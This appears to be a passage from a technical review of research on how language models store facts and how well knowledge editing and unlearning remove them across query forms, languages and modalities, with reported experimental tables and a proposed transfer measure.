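v + (v′ − v) = v′

and the model answers "1950", although layer 15 still supplies the old year. Real layers also respond to what earlier ones have added, so the arithmetic is only approximate. But it explains why an edit can work far from the stored fact, and why a successful edit may amount to suppression.

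Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. If a model must process a name in several steps before it can answer, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of those steps, wherever the knowledge comes from.

A later experiment suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, where earlier researchers had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads as especially important. Using the best edit they could find, Wang and Veitch made the model about as truthful by changing those 16 heads as by training all the heads, but changing 16 randomly chosen heads worked equally well. Of the 24 heads they tried one at a time, five were each enough alone. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so the result may apply less to individual facts. Still, researchers who report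 a successful edit should show that the same effort fails elsewhere in the model.

Other researchers think the problem is which parts of the model people have been locating. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage at which MLP layers look up a fact from the later stage at which the model extracts the answer. Methods that trace effects on the output can select either stage. The paper hypothesizes that edits should target the lookup stage, because an attacker may find another way to extract knowledge that remains in the hidden states. The hypothetical "Paris" neurons raise the same concern, since an ablation there blocks one route to the answer but leaves the stored fact intact.

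All these disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing localization methods only measures whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They further trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on texts about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's texts could change only a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups.

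They then applied several unlearning methods and checked whether the changes fell on the right weights. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows stronger signs of unlearning than one from outside it, so chance would give 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, even though it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. A simple method that was given the correct location scored 0.915.

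The researchers next trained the unlearned models on questions about other people, whose details were not meant to be forgotten. This kind of relearning can expose a blocked fact. The method with the correct location leaked the fewest email addresses. But the best ordinary method did equally well on phone and driver's license numbers, so an imprecise method doesn't always leave facts easy to recover.

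Boglioni and colleagues thus show that knowing a fact's location can help. Hase and colleagues don't rule this out, because they located facts with causal tracing, which only estimates where a fact is, and judged edits by the model's answers, not by whether the old fact could come back. Planted facts are also an artificial case, because their weights are scattered at random through the model, while normal training may concentrate a fact in a few layers or spread it over far more weights.

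The same technique could test the masks of Elhelo and colleagues. A researcher could train one model so that training on any query form for a fact changes the same small set of weights, and another so that each form changes its own set. If the mask search found equally separate parts in both models, finding separate parts would not be evidence that the model stores separate copies of a fact.

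## Finding a stage that all query forms share, and editing it

The mask search selected for parts of a model that matter for only one query form. A researcher can also search for the opposite, a stage that every retrieval route passes through. If she finds one and edits it, the fact should change in every query form at once, which is the strongest prediction of the shared-representation account. So far, researchers have had more success finding such a stage for a person or place as a whole than for a single fact.

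### One neuron for a person

Yona and colleagues looked for single neurons that identify a person, place or work, which they call entity cells. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to z, the number of standard deviations above that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

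stability = (average z)² / standard deviation of z

A neuron whose z averages 10 and varies by 2 scores 50, while one that averages 12 but varies by 9 scores only 16. So the score favors neurons that respond strongly to the name no matter what the prompt asks about it.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 198 of 200 well-known entities. The two exceptions, "Power" and "Saw", are also ordinary words.

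To see whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. At −3, the Obama neuron's recall score fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the neuron substantially reduced recall for that entity without disrupting the model in general. This intervention is harsher than ordinary ablation, which sets the activation to zero and so removes only what the neuron adds. Multiplying by −3 also subtracts three times that amount, which could interfere with recall that normally relies on other neurons too.

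They also tried to bring knowledge back with a single neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state there to an average over many entities, and then activated the neuron for the missing person. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63.3 percent of the time. The figure was 1.8 percent with the average state alone or with another entity's neuron. The researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, so 63.3 percent is probably too high. But the wrong neurons barely helped, so the right ones must carry information about the person's identity.

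Most misspellings of Obama's name had the same top neuron, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. We would expect this if different languages share a stage. But in the published list of neurons, Madrid also has the same top neuron as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy has the same one as Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to a particular entity.

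The effects were weaker in models from other families:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, recall restored by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the entity used for comparison. These models may spread an entity's identity over many neurons, which a search for the single best one would miss. The choice of neuron may also be unreliable, because the researchers used only two prompts per entity. Among roughly half a million neurons, some will give nearly the same reading on both prompts by chance, and the resulting tiny standard deviation makes their scores very high.

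### Redirecting a name to someone else

Ye and colleagues used the same idea for unlearning. Their method, rank-one concept redirection, changes one MLP layer so that the model processes "Stephen King" as if the text had named somebody else, such as Donald Trump. It has three steps:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations inside the chosen MLP layer at the last token of the name. This average is the key k, for which the layer currently returns an output v.
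2. Collect the average hidden states for King and for Trump at that layer. The desired output is v′ = v + (Trump's state − King's state), which would move the hidden state from one man to the other.
3. Change the layer's second weight matrix so that k returns something close to v′. Keys computed from 100,000 Wikipedia entries must still return what they did before.

The protection in the third step limits how far the name can move. Let p be the squared length of the part of k that lies outside the directions the protected keys use. Ye and colleagues' formula for the new weights then simplifies to

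new output = v + [p / (1 + p)] × (v′ − v)

If p is 9, the output moves 90 percent of the way to v′, and if p is 1, it moves only halfway. Some knowledge may therefore leak after the edit simply because King's key is too similar to the keys for other text.

The edit took 21 seconds. Afterward, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. The table shows how much the average probability of the right answer fell across 200 famous people. The last column gives the best result from four ordinary unlearning methods, and the best method varies by row.

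| Query form | Concept redirection | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 71% | 58% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 60% | 53% |
| Multiple choice | 25% | 20% |
| Spelling out the answer | 29% | 19% |

Redirection also did little damage to answers about other people, lowering their probability by at most 8 percent. Refusal training, the best ordinary method on open questions, lowered it by 48 percent on those questions.

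Even so, forgetting varied widely across forms. The probability of the right letter in multiple-choice questions fell only from 71 to 54 percent, although the edit targeted a stage that all the forms supposedly share. The multiple-choice route may partly bypass the edited layer. But the options also give the model another way to answer, as they do with reversed questions. If one option is *Carrie*, the model may start from the title, and an edit at King's name may not change that association. Fill-in-the-blank questions can also contain clues, such as King's full date of birth.

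The edit worked best in fairly early layers, but not the very first ones, where Ye and colleagues suggest the model hasn't yet formed a clear representation of the person. Redirecting the name to random noise worked almost as well as redirecting it to a real person, so breaking the link from King's name to the facts about him seems to be enough to stop the model from giving them. The edit doesn't change the later weights that link King to 1947, so it suppresses the fact rather than removing it, even when it affects every query form.

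### Sharing a person without sharing the fact

If a model loses everything about a person at once, it probably has a shared representation of that person. But it could still have a separate copy of his birth year for each query form, and a small extension of the toy memory shows why. Let k be the key for King's name, and let an early matrix E turn it into an identity vector, u = E k, which tells later layers whom the question is about. Suppose the open question then looks up the year in one matrix and the multiple-choice question in another:

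open question: A u = v

multiple choice: B u = v

A and B contain separate copies of the fact. If a developer changes E so that it returns zero for the name, both questions fail, just as they would if there were a single copy. But both copies are still intact, and a prompt that produces u without the name, perhaps "the author of *Carrie*", would make them available again.

In a different arrangement, the early matrix retrieves the facts themselves, and later layers pick out the one they need:

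E k = v(birth year) + v(profession) + v(birthplace)

Now the developer can subtract v(birth year) kᵀ from E. If k has length 1, the year disappears from every query form that goes through this stage, while the profession and the birthplace remain. An edit that worked like this would be evidence that the query forms share a record of the fact.

Some evidence suggests that models separate which country a question is about from what it asks about that country. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) examined groups of internal features that become active together. It found that eight of ten groups for countries began in the first layer, while the groups for what a question asked were concentrated in the last quarter to half of the network. An early stage could thus identify Spain for every query form, while later stages handle a question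 about its capital in different ways.

To find out what an edit has reached, a researcher should also ask about other facts. Suppose she uses the open question to remove King's birth year. Four kinds of change would give different patterns:

| What the edit changed | Birth year, open question | Birth year, multiple choice | King's profession | Year of India's independence (also 1947) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
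| The shared representation of King | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| A shared record of his birth year | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The model's ability to produce "1947" | Lost | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| A copy or route for open questions | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A block that covers everything about King's birth would also produce the second row, so the researcher should also try replacing his birth year with a new one, such as 1950. The new year should carry over to multiple choice and to the question about the president, without changing anything else the model says about King. She needs to test query forms that she didn't use to find the location or make the edit. She should also repeat the edit with equal effort elsewhere in the model, because Wang and Veitch's experiment showed that an edit can succeed at randomly chosen locations.

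Yona and colleagues took a step in this direction with a single fact, the name of Obama's wife. They searched for a vector to add to the hidden state at his name, in the layer of his entity cell. They optimized it to change the answer to four prompts about his spouse, with a penalty for changing six other facts, such as his birthplace and party. This is the right kind of target, but the four prompts are all sentence completions, so they can't show whether the edit would also change answers to other query forms. The vector also changes only the activations during a run, not the weights.

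### Editing the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing where to edit a model. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching, selects the parts with the largest effect on the final answer. Fact-lookup localization instead selects the MLP layers that first make the fact available inside the model.

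They found the lookup layers for athletes by training linear classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the hidden states. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For more varied facts, they first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly, then the MLP layers that supply those parts. In each case, they trained only the selected parts, using ordinary gradient descent.

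In one task, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport when completing a sentence and when choosing among four sports, where guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

| Parts that training could change | Completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
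| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 28% |
| The whole model | 0% | 20% |

With attribution patching, the model never completed the sentence correctly but still picked the right sport in 77 percent of the multiple-choice questions, which is a clear example of leakage. Editing the lookup layers prevented this, but training the whole model did almost as well, so the result is better evidence against output tracing than for precise localization.

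Editing the lookup layers had a larger advantage when the researchers edited the models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten answers after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Training the whole model, or randomly chosen parts, was again competitive on this test.

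In other tasks, the choice of location mattered less:

- When the models had to say that every player of one sport played golf, most locations worked about equally well, and the lookup layers were only slightly better in multiple choice. After retraining on half the athletes, all the models recovered fully. That isn't a fair test of storage, because a model can infer a general rule from the first half.
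- On the more varied facts, retraining recovered at most 7 percent of the answers wherever the edit had been, so it couldn't separate the methods. The lookup layers did have an advantage in multiple choice.

After the output-tracing edits, classifiers could still read the true sport almost perfectly from early hidden states. This is partly because the edits were in late layers, and changing a layer can't affect the states before it. But it does show that the true sport was still available to another route through the model.

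These experiments come closer to testing a single fact, because they change an athlete's sport but not the athlete's identity. However, the measures of side effects cover other athletes, similar facts and general knowledge. They don't test whether the model can still give the edited athlete's birthplace. Without that check, if the model can no longer give the original sport however it is asked, the cause could again be damage to its representation of the person.

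Later work also casts doubt on the idea of a single lookup stage. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on facts about 1,000 invented films. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights for only some of the tokens. This shows where the new weights matter and, unlike patching, doesn't overwrite what the model has already computed.

Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost nothing. In some cases, either place alone was enough. A model can therefore add a new fact when it reads the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering, even if it added nothing new at the name. In Gemma and Llama 3, Nief and colleagues traced much of the late retrieval to MLP layers in the last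 quarter of the network and to the attention output matrix.

Late retrieval was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to depend most on the information it added at the name. Meng and colleagues used GPT-2 XL for their causal tracing, so the well-known account of early lookup may describe that model better than newer ones. If a newer model can retrieve a fact late, editing only its early lookup layers may leave a usable record of the fact. However, these results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, and a model may store facts from pretraining differently.

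### The same fact as the second step of a question

Questions that combine two facts are a harder test, because the model may need the same fact at a different depth. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?", the model must first identify Spain. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), models tend to complete the first step in lower layers and the second in upper ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a changeover between the two steps at layer 5 of the model it studied. As with the questions about genes and drugs, the model may therefore identify Spain too late to use the layers that normally look up facts about it.

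*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can leave an edit incomplete. After a standard edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, a model answers "Hartford" when asked directly but still answers "Madrid" to the question about Picasso.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues converted GPT-J's hidden state at the last token into word probabilities after every layer. In two-step questions, the signal for the intermediate answer, such as Spain, peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When they weakened the intermediate signal in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21, the signal for the final answer in those outputs also weakened. But for direct questions, earlier research had found that models use shallow MLP layers at the subject's name. Zhang and colleagues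 conclude that the edit changed the shallow layers while the deeper ones kept the old fact. When they also edited the deeper layers, using two-step prompts, the models did significantly better on two-step questions.

The deeper layers may hold the only record of the fact rather than a second copy, and the edit may override it from an earlier layer, as Hase and colleagues suggested. A prompt about Picasso doesn't name Spain, so it wouldn't trigger the override, and the old answer would come back. A model may also answer without going through Spain, by linking "Picasso's country" directly to Madrid. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that such shortcuts matter more for weaker models and harder questions, and that longer chains don't fit a strict layer-by-layer order.

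To tell a second copy from an override, one can remove either the early or the late changes and see what remains. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with newly learned facts in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They taught OLMo-7B twenty facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. Answering takes two steps, and the new fact is the first. In a separate experiment, they taught it facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, which makes the new fact the second step.

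After training, the researchers reset either the first 24 layers or the last 8 to their original weights. The table shows the average number of wrong answers that the model ranked above the right one. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing among 20 answers would average 9.5.

| Question | No layers reset | First 24 reset | Last 8 reset | All layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence, asked directly | 0.00 | 5.10 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
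| Residence as first step | 0.00 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 9.25 |
| Mayor, asked directly | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.10 |
| Mayor as second step | 1.80 | 1.85 | 6.30 | 9.50 |

The mayor facts are the most informative. The model could still answer direct questions about them fairly well after losing either set of changes, so each set contained a usable record. But it could use a mayor fact as the second step of a two-step question only if it kept the changes in the late layers. None of the pure accounts describes this combination. Both records arose from training on a single sentence pattern, so a model can store a fact in more than one place without seeing it in several query forms.

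This arrangement doesn't by itself explain why an unlearned model fails a direct question but answers a two-step one, because a model that still has the late record can use it for both. Something must also block or override the direct route, as the early edit in the Madrid example may do. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should edit a fact at every depth. For unlearning, testing with two-step questions would show whether the late record survived an edit that stopped the model from answering the direct question.

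Storing facts in the right layers is not always enough for a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained the first fact of each pair into earlier layers and the second into later ones, and the model still couldn't combine them. Both facts in each pair were invented, while Feng and colleagues combined each new fact with one the model already knew. A model therefore also needs a working route between the stored facts.

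Feng and colleagues also tested directly whether a new route uses the stored fact or a separate copy. They assigned each city an animal, such as the tiger for Tokyo, and trained OLMo-7B on statements containing invented words, such as "John Doe dax Tokyo". They then trained it on the consequences, such as "John Doe wug the tiger". The change in weights during this second stage is what the model learned from the consequences.

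They added this difference to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. Suppose this second model had learned "John Doe dax Paris". If the added weights contain a route that reads the stored city, the model should now output the animal for Paris. If they contain a separate copy of the answer, it should output "tiger".

| Weights added | Rank of the animal for the stored city | Rank of the original animal |
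|---|---|---|
| None | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Learned after the facts | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Learned without the facts | 8.38 | 0.43 |

Here too, a rank of zero is best. The weights learned after the facts mostly acted as a route, because the answer followed the city the model had stored. They also made the original animal rank much better than chance, so the model had partly memorized the answers separately. When the model had learned the consequences without the underlying facts, it stored almost only separate answers.

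This comes close to the fact-level test, because changing a stored fact changed the answer to another kind of question. It also shows that one round of training can produce both a shared record and a partial copy. The result was weaker in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which memorized more of the original answers, and it depended on the learning rate. The experiment used 80 invented people and one kind of consequence, so it doesn't show how a model connects the many ways of asking about a fact it learned in pretraining.

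## Forgetting through one query form and testing the others

A developer who has unlearned a fact through one query form can test the other forms without looking inside the model, by asking for the fact in each form before and after unlearning and comparing how much recall drops. This shows how much the method affects the other forms, and some patterns of loss fit one account better than another. The results alone can't establish how the fact is stored, because a block can produce any amount of transfer.

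### Measuring transfer of forgetting

Raw losses in different forms aren't comparable. A model that has completely lost a fact still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Unlearning also tends to harm answers it wasn't aimed at, so part of any loss may have nothing to do with the target. This measure corrects for both problems:

fall = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

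net fall = fall on forgotten facts − fall on control facts

transfer = net fall in the tested form / net fall in the trained form

The control facts are similar facts that the developer meant to keep, asked for in the same form. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which she unlearned through open questions:

| | Open question (trained) | Multiple choice (tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0% | 25% |
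| Forgotten facts, before and after | 90%, 18% | 85%, 61% |
| Fall on forgotten facts | 72/90 = 80% | 24/60 = 40% |
| Control facts, before and after | 90%, 81% | 85%, 79% |
| Fall on control facts | 9/90 = 10% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Net fall | 70% | 30% |

The scores fell by 72 and 24 points, an uncorrected transfer of 33 percent. The model had only 60 points to lose in multiple choice, however, and after both corrections, transfer is 30/70, or about 43 percent.

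The measure is unreliable if accuracy on the trained form barely fell or if accuracy on either form started close to chance, because it then divides by a small number. It is also an average, so a transfer of 43 percent could mean that the model lost some facts entirely in multiple choice and kept the rest, or that it became a little less reliable on every fact.

### From open questions to multiple choice

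Ye and colleagues measured the average probability of the right answer in four query forms, for famous people Llama-3-8B-Instruct was supposed to forget and others it was supposed to remember. They used questions for refusal training and ordinary text about each person for gradient ascent. The table shows how much each method lowered the probability.

| Query form | Refusal training: forgotten people | Refusal training: other people | Gradient ascent: forgotten people | Gradient ascent: other people |
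|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Spelling out the answer | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

Refusal training lowered scores on questions about other people almost as much as on questions about the people the model was meant to forget. The first column is therefore not clear evidence of leakage, even though forgetting fades as the form gets further from the training questions. Subtracting the losses for other people leaves about 10 points for open questions, 5 for fill-in-the-blank and almost nothing for multiple choice. The method seems mostly to have taught the model to refuse questions about anyone, which would have little effect when the model only has to pick a letter. Ye and colleagues did see the model refuse questions unrelated to the people it was meant to forget.

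Gradient ascent was more selective, and its effect on multiple choice was larger than the table suggests. If the questions had four options, the fall from 71 to 57 percent is 31 percent of the possible drop to chance. When the change on the control facts is also subtracted, multiple choice fell about 60 percent as much as fill-in-the-blank, compared with about 40 percent in the uncorrected figures.

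Ye and colleagues attribute the weak effect on multiple choice to answer tokens that never appeared in the unlearning data. Training can lower the probability of "1947" in text about Stephen King, but it doesn't do the same for the letter A, which stands for a different answer in each question. Their spelling test comes close to isolating this effect, because it asks an open question but has the model write the answer character by character, in different tokens. Gradient ascent lowered the normal answer by 42 percent and the spelled-out one by 15 percent. Suppression of particular tokens explains this difference better than a separate stored copy, which is unlikely because hardly any training text spells out facts this way.

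But tokens can't fully explain why multiple choice and spelling are harder to affect. Concept redirection changes how the model processes a person's name and doesn't train on any answers, yet it also had its smallest effects on these two forms.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a similar split when they made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn hazardous facts about biology and computer security. Directly lowering the answer token's score stopped the model from recalling the answers but not from recognizing them in multiple choice. Methods that disrupted the model's intermediate representations removed both abilities. Recall and recognition therefore seem to share some earlier stage, although damage at that stage may leave the stored fact unchanged.

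Results for a second model, Mistral-7B, show why control facts matter. Gradient ascent lowered scores on the spelled-out answers by 55 percent, but it also lowered scores on answers about other people by 42 percent. Without that second figure, the first would look like excellent transfer. Multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 percent.

### Teaching in one language and unlearning in another

Using different languages allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can choose which languages a model learns a fact in. Xiang and colleagues took TOFU, a set of English questions about 200 invented authors, and translated it into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B all the facts in each language. They then made each copy unlearn two of the invented authors in one language at a time and asked about those two in all five languages. They repeated this with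 five different pairs of authors. Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and people agreed with its judgments 89 percent of the time.

The table shows how many points the score fell in the language the model had learned the facts in. A plus sign means the score rose.

| Taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
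| English | 93 | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

Unlearning in the same language the model was taught in removed nearly everything it had learned. When the two languages differed, the result depended heavily on the pair. Unlearning in English removed more than half of what the model had learned in Turkish but none of what it had learned in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script, a family or both.

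The authors' names may explain part of the effect of script. A name can be written in the same letters in English, German and Turkish, so a model that learns to refuse English questions about that name may also refuse Turkish ones. The Turkish loss was specific to the two authors, since scores on questions about the others fell by only 2 points. But names can't explain the whole effect, because German and English also share letters, and unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17 points.

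Before unlearning, the models scored only 4 to 16 in languages they had not been taught in, which makes the transfer measure useless for these experiments. For facts taught in Turkish and unlearned in English, the English score fell from 11 to 1 for the two authors to be forgotten and from 11 to 4 for authors the model was supposed to remember. After subtracting the second fall from the first, the net fall is 27 percent in English, compared with 53 percent in Turkish, so transfer comes out at nearly 200 percent. It is also unclear what a model that had learned nothing about these authors would score by guessing.

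The model can find a fact and still score low because it can't express the fact in the language of the question, as the access account allows. When Xiang and colleagues asked in German about facts taught in English and told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points, from 11 to about 72. English questions about facts taught in Turkish gained 33 points. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more transfer of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.50. This helps explain how unlearning in English can remove Turkish answers that the model hardly ever gave in English. Questions in the two languages share much of the route to a fact, and unlearning can change the shared part.

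### Facts taught in several languages

A model that learns a fact in five languages could store five copies of it. Xiang and colleagues also tested this case, in which every language starts with a high score. The table shows how many points Qwen lost.

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 88 | 8 | 45 | 19 | 49 |
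| Chinese | 11 | 90 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Russian | 13 | 7 | 13 | 85 | 11 |
| English, German and Turkish | 94 | 58 | 94 | 63 | 89 |
| English, Chinese and Russian | 94 | 99 | 84 | 97 | 75 |

Scores on questions about other authors fell by at most 4 points, so general damage explains little of the forgetting. By the corrected measure, transfer from English was about 52 percent to German and 9 percent to Chinese.

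Comparing facts taught in one language with facts taught in five gives some support for extra copies. Gemma2-9B, which is better than Qwen at carrying facts between languages, scored 47 on Russian questions about facts it had learned only in English. Unlearning in English removed 40 of those points, or 85 percent. When Gemma had learned the facts in all five languages, it scored 97 in Russian, and the same unlearning removed 39 points, or 40 percent. Teaching the facts in Russian had apparently added something that English unlearning didn't reach, perhaps a Russian copy or a more direct Russian route to the same record. However, Xiang and colleagues ran each Gemma experiment only once, and the contrast was much weaker for German, where unlearning removed 85 percent of the score in the first case and 72 percent in the second.

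The combined unlearning in the last two rows is harder to explain with copies. Unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score by 5 to 8 points. Unlearning in all three lowered it by 58 points, with a margin of error of 20, although the forget set contained no Chinese. If the Chinese answers had relied on a Chinese copy, that copy should have survived. Perhaps unlearning in all three languages taught the model to refuse questions about these authors in any language.

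### Transfer that works in only one direction

In Gemma, unlearning in English removed 76 of 82 points from Turkish, while unlearning in Turkish removed only 14 of 92 from English. The simplest versions of both storage accounts predict equal transfer in both directions. Erasing a single record removes it for both languages, and erasing one of two separate copies leaves the other intact. The toy memory also predicts equal transfer, because the transfer equals c, the overlap of the two keys. The unequal result suggests that the two languages reach the fact by different routes. For example, Turkish questions may pass through a stage that English unlearning changes, while English questions may not need what Turkish unlearning changes. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that the model does much of its processing in a shared space that depends most on English.

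Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found such asymmetries among ten languages. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU authors in every language, then made it unlearn two of those authors in one language at a time. They conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, the model still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French which award one author had won, but after unlearning in French, it failed to name the prize in either language. Unlearning in Farsi lowered the score for Arabic answers to 31 percent of its original value, while unlearning in Arabic barely affected Farsi.

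Their scores aren't comparable with those of Xiang and colleagues, because they measure the probability of the correct answer per token, and the TOFU answers are full sentences. If the score for a ten-token answer falls to 90 percent of its original value, the probability of the whole sentence falls to about 35 percent. A small drop in the score can therefore hide a large change in what the model writes. The score can also fall because the model now words the same fact differently.

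Farashah and colleagues found that forgetting transferred more between languages with similar grammar. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for at most 16 percent of the variation. Scores for authors the model was meant to remember also fell in a similar pattern across languages, so some of the apparent transfer is general damage to the model's knowledge.

They got a very different result with stereotypes about nationalities. Unlearning these in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The model had learned the stereotypes in its original training rather than from ten parallel translations, so more of their storage may have been shared across languages. But the unlearning also rewarded the answer "Unknown", and the habit of giving that answer could have spread to the other languages without any change to the stereotypes themselves.

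### How much of the overlap belongs to the fact?

Sondej and Yang looked more directly at one fact, that the capital of France is Paris. They computed how unlearning it in English would change the weights of Llama-3.2-1B and compared that change with the one for the same fact in other languages. In the toy memory, each change is the value v times the key, so the changes for two questions with the same answer have a similarity of exactly c.

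The similarity was 54 percent for German, 48 percent for Spanish, 16 percent for Russian and 4 percent for Portuguese. Sondej and Yang attribute the higher figures to similar words, such as "is", "ist" and "es". Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so the twelvefold difference between them suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular sentence.

Their control fact makes even the 54 percent hard to interpret. The English sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a similarity of 84 percent to the one about France, so a different fact in the same language was closer than the same fact in German. Much of the overlap must come from capitals, countries and sentence structure. To find out how much comes from the fact itself, one would have to subtract the similarity between the English sentence about France and a German sentence about Spain, which they don't report.

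Lizzo and Heck tried to separate the shared part by intervening on the weights. For each language, they identified directions in the weights involved in answering questions about the invented authors, then split them into a part common to all languages and a remainder for each. Removing the common part caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's remainder mainly affected that language. This supports a mixture of shared and separate parts, but the common part might identify the authors without containing individual facts about them.

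### Listening and reading

Switching from text to sound is a larger change of form. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that can tell the mood of a piece such as *Für Elise* from a recording or a written description. They trained the models to answer questions about music in both ways, then trained them on wrong answers and measured how much their answers to 500 other questions worsened. In all four models, answers based on descriptions worsened more than answers based on recordings.

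The runs that trained only one of the two pathways on wrong answers test for transfer. The similarity between Qwen2-Audio's answers and the correct ones started at 0.72 for recordings and 0.77 for descriptions. Training on wrong answers about recordings alone lowered it by about 0.23 for recordings and 0.26 for descriptions. Training on wrong answers about descriptions alone lowered it by about 0.22 for recordings and 0.30 for descriptions. By this score, the damage transferred almost completely. But when Liu and colleagues measured the log-probability of the right answer, training on descriptions harmed answers about recordings only about 14 percent as much as answers about descriptions.

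We can learn little from the study about where a model stores a fact. Its test used pieces that the wrong answers hadn't covered, so it measured damage to a general ability rather than the removal of particular knowledge. A recording or a description also contains the evidence for the answer, whereas a question about King's birth year doesn't. The study's lesson for unlearning is that two reasonable ways of scoring the same run can give opposite impressions of transfer.

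### Erased copies or suppressed answers

Xiang and colleagues checked whether unlearning had only blocked the answers by comparing the models' hidden states at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. For most languages, the states stayed very similar through about the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged. They conclude that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns a retrieved fact into an answer.

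This observation is weaker evidence than it seems. On the three-step account of recall, the model looks up the fact at the person's name, and attention brings it to the last token only in the upper layers, so the last token would change late even if unlearning had erased the fact at the name. Hidden states in these models are also fairly similar for unrelated questions, so high similarity doesn't prove that their contents are the same. Chinese was an exception, with clear differences as early as layer 10.

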